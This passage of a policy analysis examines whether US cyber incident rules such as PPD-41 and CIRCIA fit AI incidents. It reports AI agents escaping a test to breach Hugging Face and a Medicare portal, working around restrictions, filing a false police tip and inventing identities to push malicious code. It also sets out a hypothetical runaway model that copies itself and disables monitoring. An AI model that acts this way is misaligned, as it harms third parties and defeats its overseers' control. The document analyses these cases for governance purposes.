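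Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion. Staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the days it would have expected.

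OpenAI was much slower. Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI took a week to realise what had happened, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. OpenAI confirmed the delay in its technical report, according to Fortune (2026). Its security team may have discovered the activity internally, as OpenAI wrote in its July statement, but the discovery came too late to stop anything.

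OpenAI's investigation also found that its training may have inadvertently encouraged some of the behaviour behind the breach. In one training run, models sometimes earned rewards after exploiting parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, so the analysis is little help in judging whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner after the attack, or how quickly it told the authorities once it knew.

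### Breaches that reached government systems

An OpenAI agent had already breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was much longer than in the Hugging Face case, and the victim was a foreign government.

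On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed its own cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

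In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to reports in October by Fortune and The Business Times.

Sending a false tip through a public form is less serious than breaking into a server, although an agent acted without permission in both cases. Some of Anthropic's other cases were closer to the Hugging Face breach. CyberScoop reported that the company had disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models broke into somebody else's systems.

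On 4 August, the British government's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents using OpenAI and Anthropic models had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of its 122 test runs. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that in the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a volunteer software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

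### Who responded in Washington

The FBI was apparently the first federal agency to hear about the Hugging Face breach, and it heard from Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), also citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI noticed its agent's activity only after someone had notified the FBI. It is less clear when OpenAI itself told the government. Combs' *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) reported that the FBI declined to comment when asked, and that neither OpenAI nor the National Cyber Director's office had replied by 23 July.

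A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Kratsios runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which does not lead any of the three tasks under PPD-41.

OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident", but that description has no legal effect. There is no public sign that any federal official found the breach to be a *significant* cyber incident under PPD-41 or that agencies formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG) for it. The same is true of the Medicare breach and the cases in Anthropic's October report. Agencies may have formed a group without announcing it. There is also no public sign that the Secretary of Homeland Security declared a significant incident,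 which would have required a notice in the Federal Register.

A coordination group would have been most useful between 13 and 21 July, when Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not whose. The FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies could have compared the evidence with other attacks and asked the leading AI companies to check their own tests. After OpenAI came forward, the two companies investigated together, so a group would have had less to do, but it could still have checked that the owners of the other accounts received a warning, a job that OpenAI did itself.

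On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, writing that they were concerned the company had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, Axios reported.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Some outsiders thought OpenAI was being treated too leniently. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, had expected somebody to go to prison, Combs reported.

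### The June order and the vulnerability clearinghouse

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, about five weeks before the breach. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mainly with preventing attacks. It created a voluntary review of advanced models and a clearinghouse for software flaws.

The review applies to *covered frontier models*, those whose hacking abilities pass a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests and consults other officials to decide which models qualify. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also help choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to prepare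 their defences. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The White House (2026) launched the Gold Eagle clearinghouse in July to find and confirm software flaws, stop organisations from duplicating each other's searches, and decide which patches matter most. The Treasury leads it, with help from the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the platform that receives reports of flaws, according to The Record.

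Gold Eagle could make it harder for agents to break into computer systems. OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, and a clearinghouse could help spread the patch for such a flaw. But the order gives Gold Eagle no role in deciding who should help a victim or which agencies should meet after a breach.

Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This seems better suited to deliberate crimes than to accidents. The main federal hacking law generally applies to people who intend to gain unauthorised access, and OpenAI never told its models to attack Hugging Face.

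The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary review would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short. It also found it unclear who would pay for the clearinghouse, because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in its 2027 budget. A federal store of sensitive information about models and cyber threats could also attract hackers, an objection that companies have made to CIRCIA as well.

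The administration has also used compulsion. In June it forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later, The Record reported. It acted because of what the models might do, in the same month that Trump set up a voluntary review.

### The August framework

The order gave officials until 1 August to design the review. The White House presented the resulting framework to selected companies early that month but did not let them photograph or scan it, according to Axios' *Scoop*. The White House planned to keep the text secret, so companies had to rely largely on memory.

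Axios reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that advanced models cause before release. Its sources had other unanswered questions, including how to contact the government, who would examine the models and which models counted. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies, "you know what I mean". A White House official replied that work with industry to implement the framework was continuing.

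Axios's sources complained specifically about public reporting. The framework might still provide for confidential reports to the government, which would do more than public reports to help agencies respond quickly. Outsiders cannot check whether it does while the text is secret.

Even a well-run review before release would probably have missed the more capable model in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI wrote that the prototype was for internal use only and never intended for release, so the 30-day period would not have begun. Covino and colleagues want the government to clarify that the framework applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally. This would fix a gap, since all the agents in the breach were running inside the developer's own test.

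Another gap in the framework concerns open-weight models. On 4 August, the White House told major developers that the testing programme would not cover these models, Nextgov reported. The same day, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, promoted American open-source AI at a conference in Las Vegas. Developers cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so government testing before release would be especially valuable.

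### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September or the start of October, Trump met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies. On Sunday 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (Clark, 2026) linked the announcement to an accord at the White House. There is no evidence that this accord sets rules for responding to an AI incident.

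The Force has two leaders, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the Vice President, the secretaries of Defense and the Treasury, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, among the other members. Within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, the Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

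Trump also wants the Force to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign of CISA in the project. The omission is striking because CISA already works with infrastructure operators and leads asset response under PPD-41. Ruberry's list also leaves out the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose departments lead two of the directive's three tasks.

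CISA had already lost influence on AI before then. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) cited two sources who said the agency had a secondary role in the response to the hacking threat from Mythos and similar models. The National Cyber Director's office led the early calls with companies, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, took part. But CISA still had a role in Gold Eagle, and in October it published guidance with NIST and the NSA on AI agents that exceed their instructions.

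### How the new arrangements compare with PPD-41

| | PPD-41 | June order and August framework | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written threshold | An incident likely to cause demonstrable harm to listed national interests | A classified threshold for a model's hacking abilities; no known threshold for incidents | None announced |
| Convening rule | A White House committee orders a Cyber UCG, two agencies request one, or a listed operator has a significant incident | None known for incidents | None announced for incidents |
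| Lead agencies | The Justice Department through the FBI, DHS, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, each with its own task | The Treasury for the clearinghouse and the NSA for judging models; none named for incidents | Two named leaders, but no known division of work in an incident |
| Review afterwards | A report within 30 days after a Cyber UCG ends | None known | One general report within 120 days of the announcement |

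The NSA's threshold measures a model's capabilities, while PPD-41's depends on the harm an incident is likely to cause. A model could meet the NSA's threshold without harming anyone, and a weaker model with access to a hospital's systems could cause a disaster while falling far below it. The NSA's threshold can help officials decide which models to examine before release, but not when an incident requires several agencies to meet.

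The Force could convene quickly, since its members include some of the most senior people in government. They could also settle disagreements that a Cyber UCG would have to refer to more senior officials. But the announcement did not require them to meet after a breach, and it did not specify whom a company with a runaway agent should call.

The Force's general report could recommend new laws or a change in which department is responsible for AI. A review after each incident would be more likely to show why the Australian government heard nothing for months, or whether the FBI promptly told CISA about the attack on Hugging Face, as PPD-41 requires when other agencies have a role.

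### The argument over voluntary arrangements

Cairncross made the administration's case at the Las Vegas conference. He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which the government and companies share information, and he argued that these connections would let them adapt and fix problems quickly after a breach. He said formal regulation would harm innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). Andersen agreed that working with industry is valuable and cited Gold Eagle as an example.

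Some evidence supports this view. Hugging Face and OpenAI began cooperating within days without a government order. Microsoft had also helped Exchange customers voluntarily in 2021. The models involved in these incidents change so fast that detailed technical rules could easily fall behind.

The argument is weaker for convening agencies or reporting incidents. A rule about which officials should meet does not have to mention any particular technology. PPD-41 is more than ten years old and its basic division of labour still makes sense. Cairncross's network of connections also depends on somebody telling the government about incidents.

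No federal law required OpenAI to do that, according to Covino and colleagues. California, Illinois and New York have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but the breach probably fell below their thresholds. Even when those laws apply, they require little more than a summary. Axios noted that the European Union does require providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

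Critics of the voluntary approach want such duties in the United States. After the Hugging Face breach, Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure. Combs reported that Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, compared OpenAI's announcement to a chemical company admiring a product that had eaten through its container. Covino and colleagues proposed standard procedures for reporting incidents with internal models, including what a report should contain, who should receive it and when it should be filed.

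A duty to report would not have changed the timing much in July. Suppose OpenAI had faced a deadline like CIRCIA's, 72 hours after it reasonably believed an incident had occurred. If it formed that belief on 18 or 19 July, its report would have been due on 21 or 22 July, and it went public on 21 July. The government would have been guaranteed a report, but would have received it little or no sooner. The larger problem was that OpenAI did not notice the escape when it happened.

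The Medicare case could be different. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, a 72-hour deadline would have required it to tell the affected government months earlier. If it found out only in September, better monitoring would have helped more than a deadline. Covino and colleagues recommend both reporting procedures and better ways to detect attacks by agents, which is sensible because a company can report only what it has noticed.

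### Warnings and testimony at the end of the year

The companies whose agents were involved in these cases wanted to cooperate once they knew what had happened, but criminals who use agents will not. After the Hugging Face breach, security specialists told Axios that open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, would be able to carry out a similar attack within months. Chris Krebs, CISA's first director, advised companies to make sure they could spot an AI system operating inside their networks and shut it down fast.

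CISA's guidance on ARTEX and similar hacking toolkits deals with this kind of attacker. CISA routinely publishes such warnings and does not have to find an incident significant first. These warnings work reasonably well against methods that defenders already understand. But in the same Axios report, Andrew Rubin, the head of the security company Illumio, warned that organisations no longer had time to investigate and respond before the damage was done. If he is right, agencies will also have less time to decide whether to form a Cyber UCG.

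Congress returned to the subject in early December, when Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, testified before two House Oversight subcommittees about AI-enabled cyber incidents. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) used three recent cyber incidents and a technology outage to illustrate the challenges facing cybersecurity, and asked Congress to "shore up our institutions". The outage was a useful example because agencies may have to start working together before they know whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent that has escaped from a test.

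## Whether AI events would cross the existing thresholds

OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's database over a network and took data from it, so the July breach was plainly a cyber incident under PPD-41. Other AI events are harder to classify. Six cases, some real and some invented, show how far the existing rules go:

1. An AI agent under test breaks into another company's servers and takes some data, much as happened in July.
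2. A foreign intelligence service steals the weights of an American developer's best model. Weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it.
3. A model finds thousands of exploitable flaws in common software, but nobody has attacked them yet.
4. A model gives someone practical help in preparing a biological attack. Nobody is ill yet.
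5. A developer loses control of a model inside its own network. The model has used an engineer's password, copied itself to other machines and switched off some of the monitoring, but has harmed nobody outside.
6. A developer sends out a faulty update to a model, which then fails at hundreds of banks, hospitals and airlines on the same morning.

The table applies four tests to each case. The last column uses CISA's 2024 proposal, because the final CIRCIA rule is not yet public.

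| Case | Cyber incident under PPD-41? | Likely to cause demonstrable harm? | Could the Secretary declare it under the 2021 statute? | Substantial under CIRCIA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breach | Yes. Nobody has to intend it | Not if it is as limited as the July breach. Yes if it stops a hospital | Unlikely, because ordinary resources would probably be enough | Probably, if the victim is a covered entity and lost much data |
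| Stolen weights | Yes. The data is no longer confidential | Arguably, to national security | Possibly, but more money would not get the weights back | Yes, if the developer is a covered entity |
| Thousands of flaws | If officials choose to treat them as one | Only if attacks look likely | Probably not before an attack is imminent | No. Nothing has happened to any system |
| Biological attack | No. Every computer works as intended | The test does not apply without a cyber incident | Very doubtful | No |
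| Loss of control | Yes. The developer's own systems are in danger | Hard to show | Doubtful, for the same reason | Unclear |
| Faulty update | Yes, if systems stop or data becomes wrong | Yes, if essential services fail | Probably not, because the update was authorised | No, once the cause is certain |

The theft of model weights comes closest to passing all four tests. The biological case could kill the most people, but it probably fails all four.

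### Where the definitions stretch

PPD-41 does not require an attacker, so officials could convene over a faulty model update as readily as over a hack. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), a paper from the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a NIST warning about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same model and may therefore fail together. Officials could treat hundreds of such failures as one group of related incidents.

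Whether an AI failure would cross the threshold depends largely on how the model fails. If it stops responding, hospitals and banks lose a system they need. If it writes wrong doses into patient records, the hospital's data loses its integrity. But if doctors read wrong answers on a screen and act on them, no stored data has changed, so officials would struggle to call this a cyber incident, even if hundreds of patients fell ill. Officials might also be slow to notice the failure. ARI points out that a model's answers vary with the context, which makes it hard to tell from its behaviour that it has got worse.

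The provision on vulnerabilities helps with the third case. Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws by April 2026, according to ARI. Officials could argue that these flaws should be treated as a group because anyone with a similar model could soon find them too. They would still have to conclude that harm was likely, and it may not be while the developer is privately reporting the flaws to the companies that can fix them. If the list leaked, harm could quickly become likely. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse already handles the routine work of telling defenders what to fix first, using models such as Mythos, according to S&P Global (2026). A Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG) would be useful mainly if attackers could exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

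PPD-41 also covers near misses that CIRCIA would leave out. In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations. ARI found that only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Officials could have treated this as an imminent danger under PPD-41, but CIRCIA's proposed rule requires an incident to produce one of the four listed results. Amazon's customers would therefore probably have had nothing to report.

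When an AI agent breaks into a company, the CIRCIA test depends mostly on what the victim lost. CISA wrote in its proposal that meaningful data theft or persistent access by an unauthorised third party would typically count as substantial. Hugging Face stopped its intruder within about three days and lost a limited set of data, so even a covered entity in its position might have been unsure whether it had to report.

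Only the organisation that suffers the impact must report it. A developer whose agent did the damage would therefore have no duty to report the victim's losses, even if the developer was a covered entity and the only company that knew where the agent had come from.

CIRCIA's good-faith exemption may also leave a loophole, because the system owner who requested the work doesn't have to be the victim. An AI developer could argue that a test on its own machines qualifies, even if the agent then escaped and affected someone else's systems. This argument is weak because the victim never agreed to the test, but CISA could still rule it out in one sentence.

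### Where the definitions break

A person who asks a model how to spread a disease uses a computer network, but the network works as its owners intended. Since no system or data is in danger, this is not a cyber incident under PPD-41, and officials do not apply the directive's test for harm.

The FBI could still investigate, and other laws deal with biological weapons. The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), which contains the full text of PPD-41 and its annex, also requires the Cyber Response Group to work with the Counterterrorism Security Group when a significant cyber incident needs experts from several fields. But this applies only if there is a significant cyber incident, so an AI company that noticed a dangerous conversation could not use PPD-41 to bring the FBI, the health agencies and CAISI together.

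The 2021 statute might cover the biological case by accident. Its definition of an incident, borrowed from the U.S. Code (2018), includes violations of "acceptable use policies". AI companies commonly have policies that forbid using their models to make weapons. On a literal reading, breaking such a policy would be an "incident" even if no computer was in danger, though Congress probably meant cases like an employee misusing an office computer. In any case, a declaration would pay mainly for technical help with computers, which would do little against a disease. CIRCIA's definition does not mention acceptable use policies.

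The same words matter for *distillation*, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. In April 2026, the White House science office described "industrial-scale campaigns" to do this to American models, according to ARI. The rival may violate the developer's terms of use without hacking into any system. The country may lose much the same thing through distillation as through the theft of a model, but Raunak and Cihon classify theft as an attack on AI and list distillation to make an uncensored copy under misuse.

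Physical attacks also fit the definition awkwardly. Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. A similar strike in the United States would disable computers, but it would not be carried out through a network. Officials could argue that the outage "occurs on" a network, though the general plan for disasters would be the more natural choice.

Loss of control, by contrast, is a cyber incident from the start, but nobody can show that harm to the country is likely. An engineer might put the chance that a model escapes and causes a disaster at one in fifty. PPD-41 gives officials no clear basis for acting on that estimate, even if the disaster would be very large.

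A rough calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that convening a group costs the government $5 million in staff time, and that acting early would prevent $1 billion of damage if the disaster happened. Convening is worthwhile whenever

probability of disaster > $5 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.5%

If the chance of disaster is one in fifty, the expected saving is $20 million, four times the cost. Officials who waited until disaster was more likely than not would be using a threshold 100 times too high. These figures are invented, and they leave out the fact that senior officials would stop paying attention to a group that met too often. But that harm would have to be enormous to justify waiting for even odds.

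CIRCIA fits this case poorly as well. In CISA's example of persistent access, the intruder is a "third party", whereas the runaway model is the developer's own software on the developer's machines. If the model was running in an authorised test, the developer could also claim the good-faith exemption.

### Which AI companies the rules reach

CIRCIA covers only organisations in a critical infrastructure sector "as defined in Presidential Policy Directive 21", issued in 2013. AI is not one of the 16 sectors. A large AI developer would probably still be covered, because it sells software and computing services, which belong to the information technology sector, and exceeds the small-business size limit. If CISA drops the size criterion, as many companies want, the developer would be covered only if it met one of the criteria specific to that sector. A start-up with thirty employees and a dangerous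 model might meet neither the size criterion nor any of the sector criteria.

Former officials seem to consider AI's status as critical infrastructure unsettled. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reported that Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, expects the government to cover at least the most advanced models one day, under a new or existing sector. Bob Kolasky, former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that data centre operators and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would eventually receive the designation.

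The list behind PPD-41's mandatory trigger is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes an AI developer. Executive Order 13636, whose section 9 closely matches PPD-41's description of the list, barred the Secretary of Homeland Security from listing commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services. That would seem to exclude a chatbot, though perhaps not the data centres that run it. If no AI developer is on the list, even a disastrous theft of model weights would lead to a Cyber UCG only if a White House committee ordered it or if two agencies asked for it.

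### Should AI become a critical infrastructure sector?

In August 2026, ARI proposed that the President make AI the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include companies and facilities whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. That covers model developers, AI data centres, makers of specialised chips, and platforms that deliver models to customers.

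The paper uses four criteria that CISA had proposed for judging new sectors:

- the sector's parts serve common functions;
- a disruption would be debilitating for security, the economy or public health;
- existing rules do not manage its risks adequately;
- the sector would benefit from more coordination.

AI arguably meets all four. The case is strongest for the third, because no agency regulates training-data tampering, weight theft and dependence on a few models as a single set of risks.

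The new sector would have its own sector agency, which could set security standards with companies and pass them intelligence. ARI also wants the government to identify the sector's "systemically important entities", the companies whose failure would matter most. Johnson reported that a designation also gives companies access to federal help, often free, including incident response and tailored threat intelligence.

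Creating an AI sector would have a limited effect under PPD-41. A sector's agency must join any Cyber UCG for an incident that affects the sector, and can be one of the two agencies that request a group. But Johnson reported that ARI wants CISA to be the agency for AI, and CISA's parent department can already make such a request, as can the Commerce Department. Neither department would gain a new power to convene a group by taking on the AI sector, though it would need a surge plan and a trained senior executive for AI. The definitions of an incident would stay the same, so the biological case would still fall outside them.

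Designating a new sector might not be enough to bring it under CIRCIA's reporting rules either. ARI expects that it would be, but the statute refers to sectors as a 2013 directive defined them, so a company could argue that a sector created in 2026 or 2027 doesn't count. CISA would probably have a counterargument, but Congress could remove the doubt by changing the reference.

At a House hearing in April, Representative Andy Ogles complained that the current framework "does not clearly answer" which agency is responsible for the security of data centres, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) went further, arguing that no federal agency is responsible for leading a national response to an attack on a data centre. That is too strong for cyberattacks,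 because PPD-41 names lead agencies regardless of the victim's sector. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral who testified at the same hearing, described data centres as part of the communications and information technology sectors, for which DHS is already responsible.

An analysis of Australia's critical infrastructure law gives the proposal some support. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy group, tested the law on hypothetical AI scenarios. In one, a foreign actor rents computing power in Sydney to build an AI model for cyberattacks. The law does not cover the data centre because it does not mainly serve critical infrastructure, so the centre need not register information about who is renting its computers. In another, a data centre has an outage, and the government can direct the affected companies but not the data centre itself. A law that covers only AI's important customers may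 therefore not reach the facility where an emergency begins.

However, the government recently considered new sectors and decided not to add any. A council of 30 departments and agencies reviewed the list of sectors before President Biden renewed it in 2024, according to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. Officials rejected space because so many existing sectors already used it, and the bioeconomy because its risks were not unique enough. ARI replies that AI's risks are unique and that AI, unlike space, has no adequate regulator. This answers the bioeconomy objection well but the space objection less well, because ARI's own evidence is that AI is now used across government, finance, energy and software.

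Yinuo Geng's *Why a Critical Infrastructure Designation for Cloud Won't Enhance Security* (CSIS, 2023) made a similar case against making cloud computing a critical infrastructure sector. Geng argued that the industry changes too fast to define, that competition already pushes providers to restore service quickly, and that many breaches result from customers' own settings. Geng wanted existing sectors to get better guidance on using the cloud. The problem of definition also applies to AI, since the proposed sector includes everything from chip factories to chatbots. The point about customers applies less well, because a hospital can correct its storage settings but cannot repair a model's weights or stop a spy from copying them. Competition also gives a developer little reason to pay for the harm that a stolen model does to everyone else.

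Johnson reported that Hayden predicted a turf war over who would lead a new sector, since Commerce and the Treasury have recently been prominent in AI policy. Kolasky warned that telling AI companies to "function like the other 16 sectors" would help little, because those sectors work in such different ways.

DHS has meanwhile created an easier alternative, ANCHOR-CI, a system of councils for infrastructure companies that began in July 2026. AFCEA reported that its members can include companies in emerging industries, and a CyberScoop commentary suggested that one of its cross-sector councils could deal with AI threats. CISA's director can also use the system to add individual companies to existing sectors. But a seat on a council probably would not by itself make a company a covered entity under CIRCIA.

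On balance, designation would be a modest improvement for stolen weights and faulty updates, where it matters that an agency already knows the company and its systems. It would do little for the other cases. The President could get much of the benefit sooner by making an existing sector agency clearly responsible for AI developers.

### Grading a loss of control

Officials would have to assign a level on the severity schema, and the scoring system behind it takes eight inputs. In the fifth case, they would probably choose level 2, because the model's behaviour "may" affect national security but the harm is not yet demonstrably likely. An official who thought the model was about to escape could defend level 5. The schema's column for the attacker's intent would be empty, because the model may only have been trying to finish a task, as OpenAI's models apparently were in July.

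The next table uses the weights and values invented earlier for the power company, with blank inputs counted as zero.

| Input | What officials could enter | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | None. The developer's services still work | 0 |
| Observed activity | Presence inside the network | 7.5 |
| Location | Critical system management is the nearest fit | 10.5 |
| Information impact | A core password taken | 8 |
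| Recoverability | Nobody can predict when the developer will have found every copy | 7.5 |
| Actor | Blank. The input describes attackers, and this is the developer's own software | 0 |
| Cross-sector dependency | Blank. DHS has no AI sector to analyse | 0 |
| Potential impact | Blank. The input asks what would happen if the developer lost all service | 0 |
| **Total** | | **33.5** |

If officials gave the three blank inputs their highest values, the score would rise from 33.5 to 68.5, so more than half of the total would come from guesses. The last of the three is the most misleading because an official could fill it in with a reasonable-looking estimate of the effects of an outage at the developer. The danger comes from the model continuing to run, so it might be best for the country if the developer shut everything down.

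### An adapted definition, as an illustration

The following wording is only an illustration. No agency or author has proposed it.

A *significant AI event* is an AI event, or a group of related AI events, that meets either of two criteria: (a) it is likely to result in demonstrable harm to any of the six interests in PPD-41; or (b) it creates a credible danger of mass casualties, or of comparable harm to national security, unless the organisation responsible can show that it has contained the danger. An event can qualify even if nobody intended it and no computer system was compromised. A model's abilities alone do not count as an event.

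Part (a) keeps PPD-41's test of harm but drops the requirement for a cyber incident. Part (b) replaces "likely" with "credible" for the worst outcomes. Its last clause resembles the safety case that Cilluffo and Sellers would require from developers, but under this clause a failure to give reassurance only brings agencies together and does not stop anyone's work.

| Case | Result | How it could miss a real danger | How it could raise a false alarm |
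|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breach | No, if limited. Yes, if the agent reaches systems on which lives depend | The agent spreads before any victim notices | Officials assume the worst because nobody knows whose agent it is |
| Stolen weights | Yes, if the model has dangerous abilities | The thief trains a harmless-looking model to be dangerous | Anyone can already download a model just as capable |
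| Thousands of flaws | Only if attackers have the flaws or soon will | Criminals find the same flaws on their own | Officials meet every time a new model finds more |
| Biological attack | Yes, once there is evidence of a real plan | The person uses an open-weight model at home | A novelist asks alarming questions |
| Loss of control | Yes, unless the developer can account for every copy | The developer is wrong about containment, or tells nobody | The model is too weak to do much harm |
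| Faulty update | Yes, if essential services fail | The errors are too subtle for anyone to connect | Customers switch to another model within an hour |

The adapted definition covers the biological plan and the loss of control before anyone is hurt. PPD-41 does not reliably do this, and NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident does not either, because it requires actual harm.

Rewording the threshold would not fix several of the misses, because officials cannot respond to events they never hear about, such as a conversation on somebody's home computer or an escape that the developer keeps secret. Part (b) especially depends on disclosure, because the developer has most of the evidence about whether it has contained the danger. A developer that does not want outside inspection could give a confident but mistaken assurance that it has. The government would need independent specialists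 who could check that assurance, and permission for them to examine the evidence.

False alarms are most likely with software flaws, because models now find so many of them. Officials could leave flaws to Gold Eagle unless there was evidence that an attacker had them. For the biological case, they would need evidence beyond a suspicious conversation, such as an attempt to buy materials. Each of these limits would make false alarms less likely but increase the chance of missing a real emergency. Since a group has no power to give orders, a few unnecessary meetings seem acceptable if they mean fewer misses, at least for dangers on the scale of part (b).

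### One threshold or two

The best argument for a separate AI threshold is that the cyber threshold uses the wrong criteria for the two cases where time may matter most. Whether a network is at risk is irrelevant when someone is using AI to plan a biological attack. With a runaway model, officials need to know what it can do and whether anyone can stop it. Stretching "cyber incident" to fit such cases would also encourage officials to call computer specialists first, when they might need doctors.

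Critics could fairly object that two overlapping thresholds would slow the response. Five of the six cases can count as cyber incidents, and officials may not know at first that AI is involved. Hugging Face knew AI was involved, but OpenAI didn't announce that its models were responsible until eight days after the attack ended. If the government had one group for hackers and another for runaway AI, officials could have spent much of that time deciding which group should meet. Both groups might then have asked the same few engineers for the same records.

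Overlap between government groups is already a concern. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) warned that the councils under ANCHOR-CI could duplicate meetings for companies with few staff to spare, and urged DHS to define each council's purpose and merge existing efforts where possible. That warning was about regular meetings. Duplication would be worse in an emergency, when the people attending would also be trying to stop the damage.

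Most of the delay, though, would come from having two groups rather than two definitions. The same group could convene for either a significant cyber incident or a significant AI event, so officials would not have to choose between the labels before meeting. PPD-41 already combines groups in a similar way when a cyberattack causes physical damage.

The President could make this change to PPD-41 without Congress, because the directive is a presidential document. The change would not make the response fund available or require any company to report. Both depend on definitions in the 2021 statute and CIRCIA, which only Congress can amend.

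## Whether a coordination group of this kind could run an AI emergency

A Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG) may be the wrong group to run the response to an AI emergency, even if officials agree that the event is serious enough for several agencies to act together. The White House designed it mainly to deal with hackers and damaged networks.

### What the group already offers

Agencies could already use a Cyber UCG in an AI emergency without a new law or budget line. Two agencies can start one, and companies can join, as they did in the response to the Microsoft Exchange hack. When the group dissolves, officials have to review how it performed.

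A coordination group could also draw on some existing preparation. In the annex to PPD-41, the White House told agencies to practise the directive's rules in their cyber exercises. They must also keep a pool of staff trained in the National Incident Management System, the common method that American emergency services use for fires and floods. A new AI agency would have to train such people from scratch.

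A Cyber UCG's review would improve on how the government handled its most forceful AI decision so far. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models and then lifted the restrictions. Some observers found the process behind the reversal opaque, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The UCG's review need not be public either, but agencies would at least have to record what they did and correct their plans.

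### No power to switch off a model

A Cyber UCG cannot order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but its members keep their own legal powers. The June case shows how broad one of those powers can be.

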